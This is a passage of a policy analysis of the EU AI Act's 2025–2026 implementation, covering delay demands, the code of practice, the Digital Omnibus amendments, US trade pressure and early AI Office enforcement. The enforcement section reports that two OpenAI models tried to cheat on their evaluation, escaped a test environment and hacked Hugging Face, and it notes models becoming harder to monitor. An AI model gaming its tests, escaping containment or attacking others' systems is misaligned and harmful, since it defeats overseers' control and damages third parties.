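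A few days earlier, investors and dozens of start-ups, including the video-generation company Synthesia, the coding company Lovable and the scooter operator Voi, had published their own open letter in the news outlet Sifted asking for a pause in enforcement. Some accounts treat the two letters as one, but they had different organisers.

### Whether late standards justified a delay

For general-purpose models, the missing document was the code, because no harmonised standard existed. Providers had good reason to complain, because the law had allowed them three months, but on 3 July they had less than one month left and still no final text.

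That might justify a delay of about three months, but not two years. The timetable already included a year without fines and two years' grace for older models. The large developers had also been commenting on drafts since November 2024, so few of the commitments can have surprised them.

It was also almost too late for a legal delay. Covington had calculated in June that Parliament's last session before the summer break would start on 7 July, and that Parliament and the member states would need a deal before 10 July. Four days before that session, the signatories asked the Commission for a proposal. Even at the record pace of the sustainability directive, the EU could not have postponed the duties before they started.

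The argument for a pause was much stronger for high-risk systems. A journalist at the Commission's briefing on 4 July said the standards were not expected until the summer of 2026, when the rules for hiring software and other sensitive uses were due to start. A company can comply without a harmonised standard, but it has to work out for itself what the law requires and loses the presumption of conformity. Small companies would find this hardest.

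The journalist also cited an interview in which Virkkunen had said that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. If the standards were finished in the summer of 2026, the rules would then apply from the summer of 2027, a delay of about one year.

Tying the date to the standards is also risky because, as Standerski warned, a postponement could let industry slow down its own work on them. He described two fears: that a conditional date would never arrive, and that a fixed delay of, say, six months would leave everyone in the same position when it ended. A delay with a fixed final date would address the first fear but not the second.

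### The Commission's answer

On 4 July, the day after the letter, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters: "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period ..." He said the deadlines were in a law that Parliament and the member states had adopted, and the Commission's job was to enforce it. He added that "there's very little we can do about it" (European Commission, *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025*, 2025).

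The refusal was narrower than it sounded, because although the Commission could not change the dates by itself, only it could propose a law to change them. Regnier mentioned a "simplification omnibus" due later in the year and did not say that it would leave the AI Act's dates unchanged. Virkkunen had said in the interview with POLITICO that she would decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Asked to confirm this, Regnier neither repeated nor withdrew it. He said only that the standards "will be ready when they will be ready".

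He also suggested that the code's signatories might not have to apply it until the end of the year, and the Commission was willing to discuss the date with industry. According to Claims Journal, the AI Board was also discussing the timing. Such a delay would have left the legal duties in force from August while companies waited to use the main tool for meeting them. The Commission later promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith during the first year, which gave them much of the same relief without changing any dates.

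Opponents of delay were not reassured, and in July academics, experts and civil society organisations wrote to the Commission that they "firmly oppose any attempt to delay or re-open" the Act. Their letter was the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. They treated delaying the Act and reopening it as one threat. The business letter supports this view, because its signatories wanted the two-year delay partly to change the rules.

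Kai Zenner, head of staff to the German MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that his office had warned during the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short. He still wanted regulators to implement the law as well as they could, because the worst outcome would be for the EU to look as if it gave up its plans at "just a little bit of opposition". Eduardo Ustaran, a privacy lawyer at Hogan Lovells, disagreed that a delay would be so damaging. He thought some extra time could help regulators as well as companies, provided that companies kept working towards compliance. They could both be right about different rules. There was a practical reason to delay the high-risk rules, but suspending the general-purpose duties a month before they started would have looked much more like giving in.

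### Who signed the code

The final code came out on 10 July, and the August date did not change. In May, POLITICO had written that the code's success depended on whether Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed. All but Meta did, and so did Microsoft. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

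Google said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the early drafts had. The company still worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. It had raised largely the same objections with the German government in February. The copyright objection was weaker by July, after the chairs had dropped the commitment on third-party datasets.

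Kaplan announced Meta's refusal on LinkedIn, writing that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted by News From The States. Google made a similar complaint about scope but signed anyway, so that complaint alone does not explain Meta's choice. Refusing was also unlikely to remove the legal uncertainty, because Meta remains bound by the Act and probably has to measure its own methods against the code. Meta could have signed a single chapter, as xAI did. It signed none, which suggests that it either objected to all three or wanted to make a political point.

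Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was among those who asked for the two-year pause, and his company signed the code within weeks. These positions are consistent, because a company can want a law to start later and still choose the easiest way to comply once it knows the law will start on time.

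## The Digital Omnibus, US trade pressure and the start of enforcement, August 2025 to December 2026

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, although in July its spokesperson had ruled out a delay. The proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), was part of a wider package to simplify the EU's digital laws. It did not change the start date for the rules on general-purpose models, whose providers had been under their new duties since August.

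### A delay tied to the standards

The Commission's main reason for seeking a delay was that companies did not yet have what they needed to comply. The harmonised standards for high-risk systems and much of the official guidance were late. Member states had also been slow to name supervisory authorities and the bodies that certify products. The Commission argued that keeping the original dates would raise costs and slow innovation.

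The proposal tied the start of the high-risk rules to a Commission decision that enough support was available, rather than simply pausing them for two years. That support could be standards, the Commission's own guidelines or "common specifications", which are technical rules the Commission can adopt itself. The rules would start six months after the decision for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products. If no decision came, they would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. For instance, if the Commission had decided on 1 December 2026 that the support was ready, the rules on hiring software would have applied from 1 June 2027.

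The final dates addressed the Polish minister's fear that a conditional deadline would never arrive, but companies still could not tell when they would have to comply. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called this a "moving target", and SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that the uncertain timing could make things more complex, although the proposal was meant to simplify them.

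The Commission did no impact assessment, saying that the changes were "technical in nature" and that there were no policy options worth comparing. The second claim is hard to accept, since Parliament and the Council had each settled on a different option by the following March. The Commission estimated that the whole proposal would save €297 million to €433 million. It expected no change in the effect on fundamental rights because the requirements would stay the same, but it did not account for the extra time during which people applying for jobs or loans would lack their protection.

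### How much the pressure explains

According to the Commission, its consultations "converged on the need for a simplified application of some of the digital rules". It received 718 responses in the spring and 513 in the autumn, and held many bilateral meetings. These figures cover the whole digital package, so they don't show how many respondents wanted to delay the AI Act. The law firm Cooley traced the proposal to "serious concerns" among industry and member states about the pace of implementation.

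The standards were late, which alone could justify some delay, but the Commission could have tried to fill the gap with common specifications and guidelines instead of changing the law. Several other parts of the proposal had nothing to do with standards, such as dropping companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI and ending the registration of some systems. These look more like the "further simplification" that the business leaders had requested in July. Mondaq's *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* also quotes a broader motive from the economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, who said that Europe could not accept the consequences of "failing to keep up".

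Pressure from European industry and governments probably explains more of the omnibus than pressure from Washington. The US Mission had complained mainly about the code for general-purpose models, and the Commission left the duties underlying the code in place. American companies benefit from the high-risk delay, but so do European banks and manufacturers. Still, Europeans and Americans were pushing in the same direction, and Commission officials may have considered both.

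### What Parliament and the Council changed

The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026. Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a provisional deal early on 7 May, as the European Parliament (2026) announced. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The EU published it on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems would otherwise have started.

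Both institutions rejected the conditional dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. They adopted the Commission's latest possible dates as fixed dates instead. The table compares the result with the two-year delay the business leaders asked for in July 2025.

| Duties | Original start | Start after a two-year delay | Start under the amended Act | Delay granted |
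|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | August 2027 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | August 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in products | 2 August 2027 | August 2029 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The EU delayed the rules for which the argument about missing standards was strongest. Companies got two-thirds of the delay they had asked for on stand-alone systems, half on products and none on general-purpose models. These delays are the longest that the Commission's proposal had allowed, and they apply even if the standards are ready early.

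Paul, Weiss pointed out that the rules will start even if the standards are late again. The legislators told the Commission to have the supporting measures ready "in due time", but set no consequence if it fails. Some of its deadlines are tight. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale, three months before the rules for stand-alone systems begin.

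### Whether it was deregulation

In July 2025, EDRi and other civil society groups had warned against delaying the Act and reopening it, which they treated as a single threat, and the omnibus later did both. The Commission, the Council and Parliament all call the omnibus simplification without deregulation, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

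As a description of the requirements, that is mostly fair, largely because Parliament and the Council restored some of what the Commission had tried to remove:

- Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the Act no longer requires a particular level.
- A provider that works in a sensitive field but concludes that its system is not high-risk must still register it, in a simplified form. Paul, Weiss credited this to objections from the EU's data protection bodies.
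- Companies may use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to detect bias only where "strictly necessary". The Commission had proposed a looser test.

Some requirements became lighter. Mid-sized companies get simpler paperwork and lower caps on fines, and a narrower definition of "safety component" takes some AI in products out of the high-risk category. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, but the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machines, to apply by 2 August 2028.

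A less visible but more serious effect of the delay is that it exempts more products from the high-risk rules. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after they take effect. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay on sale without meeting them, and so can every later copy of the same model. The original Act had a similar exemption for systems sold before August 2026, and the omnibus extends it to another 16 months of new products. Many AI products change often enough to lose the exemption fairly soon, and those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but the rest can stay exempt indefinitely.

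Reopening the Act also let legislators make it stricter. In March both institutions added a ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed the ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers purpose-built "nudifier" apps, as well as general image generators if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Paul, Weiss linked the ban to investigations that regulators in Brussels, London and Dublin had opened into sexualised images made with tools such as Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X.

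Generative AI companies also won a short delay. The Act requires them to mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 got until 2 December to comply, while newer systems had to comply from August. The Commission and the Council had wanted six extra months for the older systems and Parliament had wanted three, and they settled on four.

### The AI Office and the code

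The AI Office already had sole charge of supervising general-purpose models. Under the omnibus, it also oversees most AI systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It oversees AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines as well. National authorities remain responsible for some fields, including policing, border control and finance.

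For these systems, the AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. It can also charge daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies. Companies benefit from dealing with one regulator instead of up to 27. But a large American developer now faces a single authority with power over both its model and its main products, which is not what the US government had asked for.

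The omnibus affects the code only through a technical change, which removes the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. The legislators reasoned that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Providers can rely on a code once the authorities have assessed it as adequate, which settles the earlier doubt about whether signatories had to wait for an implementing act before using the code as evidence.

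### US tariff threats

While the EU was amending the Act, the US government turned to trade policy to press the EU over its digital rules. President Trump had repeatedly warned the EU about fining American technology companies. In June 2026 he threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

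In July, members of Congress urged President Trump to open a Section 301 investigation into two other EU laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the president impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices are "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory".

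Trump announced such an investigation on 24 July. The day before, the EU had fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest platforms, for steering users of Google's search engine and app store towards Google's own services. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). The threat was credible because his administration had used Section 301 that same week for double-digit tariffs on more than 60 countries over forced labour.

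Two later disputes are easy to confuse with this one. In August the US complained about EU supply-chain laws and accused the EU of helping China evade tariffs (Euronews, *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc*, 2026). On 25 November it proposed tariffs over excess industrial capacity, not digital rules, on some goods from 14 trading partners, listed in Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026).

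As reported, none of these threats or measures mentions the AI Act. The Section 301 investigation also came too late to affect the omnibus, which the Council had approved in June and the EU published on the day of Trump's announcement. But the investigation could still affect enforcement, because Trump complained about fines on American technology companies in general, and nine days later the AI Office gained the power to fine most of the same companies. Any large AI Act fine would probably provoke the same reaction, and the Commission has to expect that when it decides whether to impose one.

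The Commission has not retreated in public. The Financial Times reported that after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that a weakened Trump would make one more likely. Uuk (2026) summarises the report in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI.

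### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, the date set in the original Act. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission had separately estimated that the omnibus's new tasks would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff.

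The unit had a difficult case before it started. In July, two OpenAI models trying to cheat on their own evaluation broke out of a secure test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Stan called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. Loss of control is one of the four risks that OpenAI, as a signatory of the code, must always assess.

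On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their duties under Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, described the earlier supervision as "very cooperative". He read the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready, and to have signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the AI Office is already using the code to assess companies that refused to sign it, including Meta. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for downstream companies that have problems with a model provider.

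In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents at both companies. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. According to an article in Rapporteur summarised by Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

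In an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the heads of EU governments, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called for full enforcement of the Act and the code. Others, including two MEPs and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. They argued that the risk had changed sharply during 2026, as new models gained dangerous hacking abilities and some attacked European IT systems. They wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fine companies or remove models from the market.

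Four months is too short a time to call the AI Office slow. An incident does not by itself prove a breach of the Act, and officials need the companies' answers before they can show that one occurred. The signatories' other complaint, that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, is harder to answer. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for instance on computing power and test results. Requests for information produce more declarations from the same companies. To check them, the AI Office has to test the models itself, and 36 people is a small staff for that when several developers release new models every few months.
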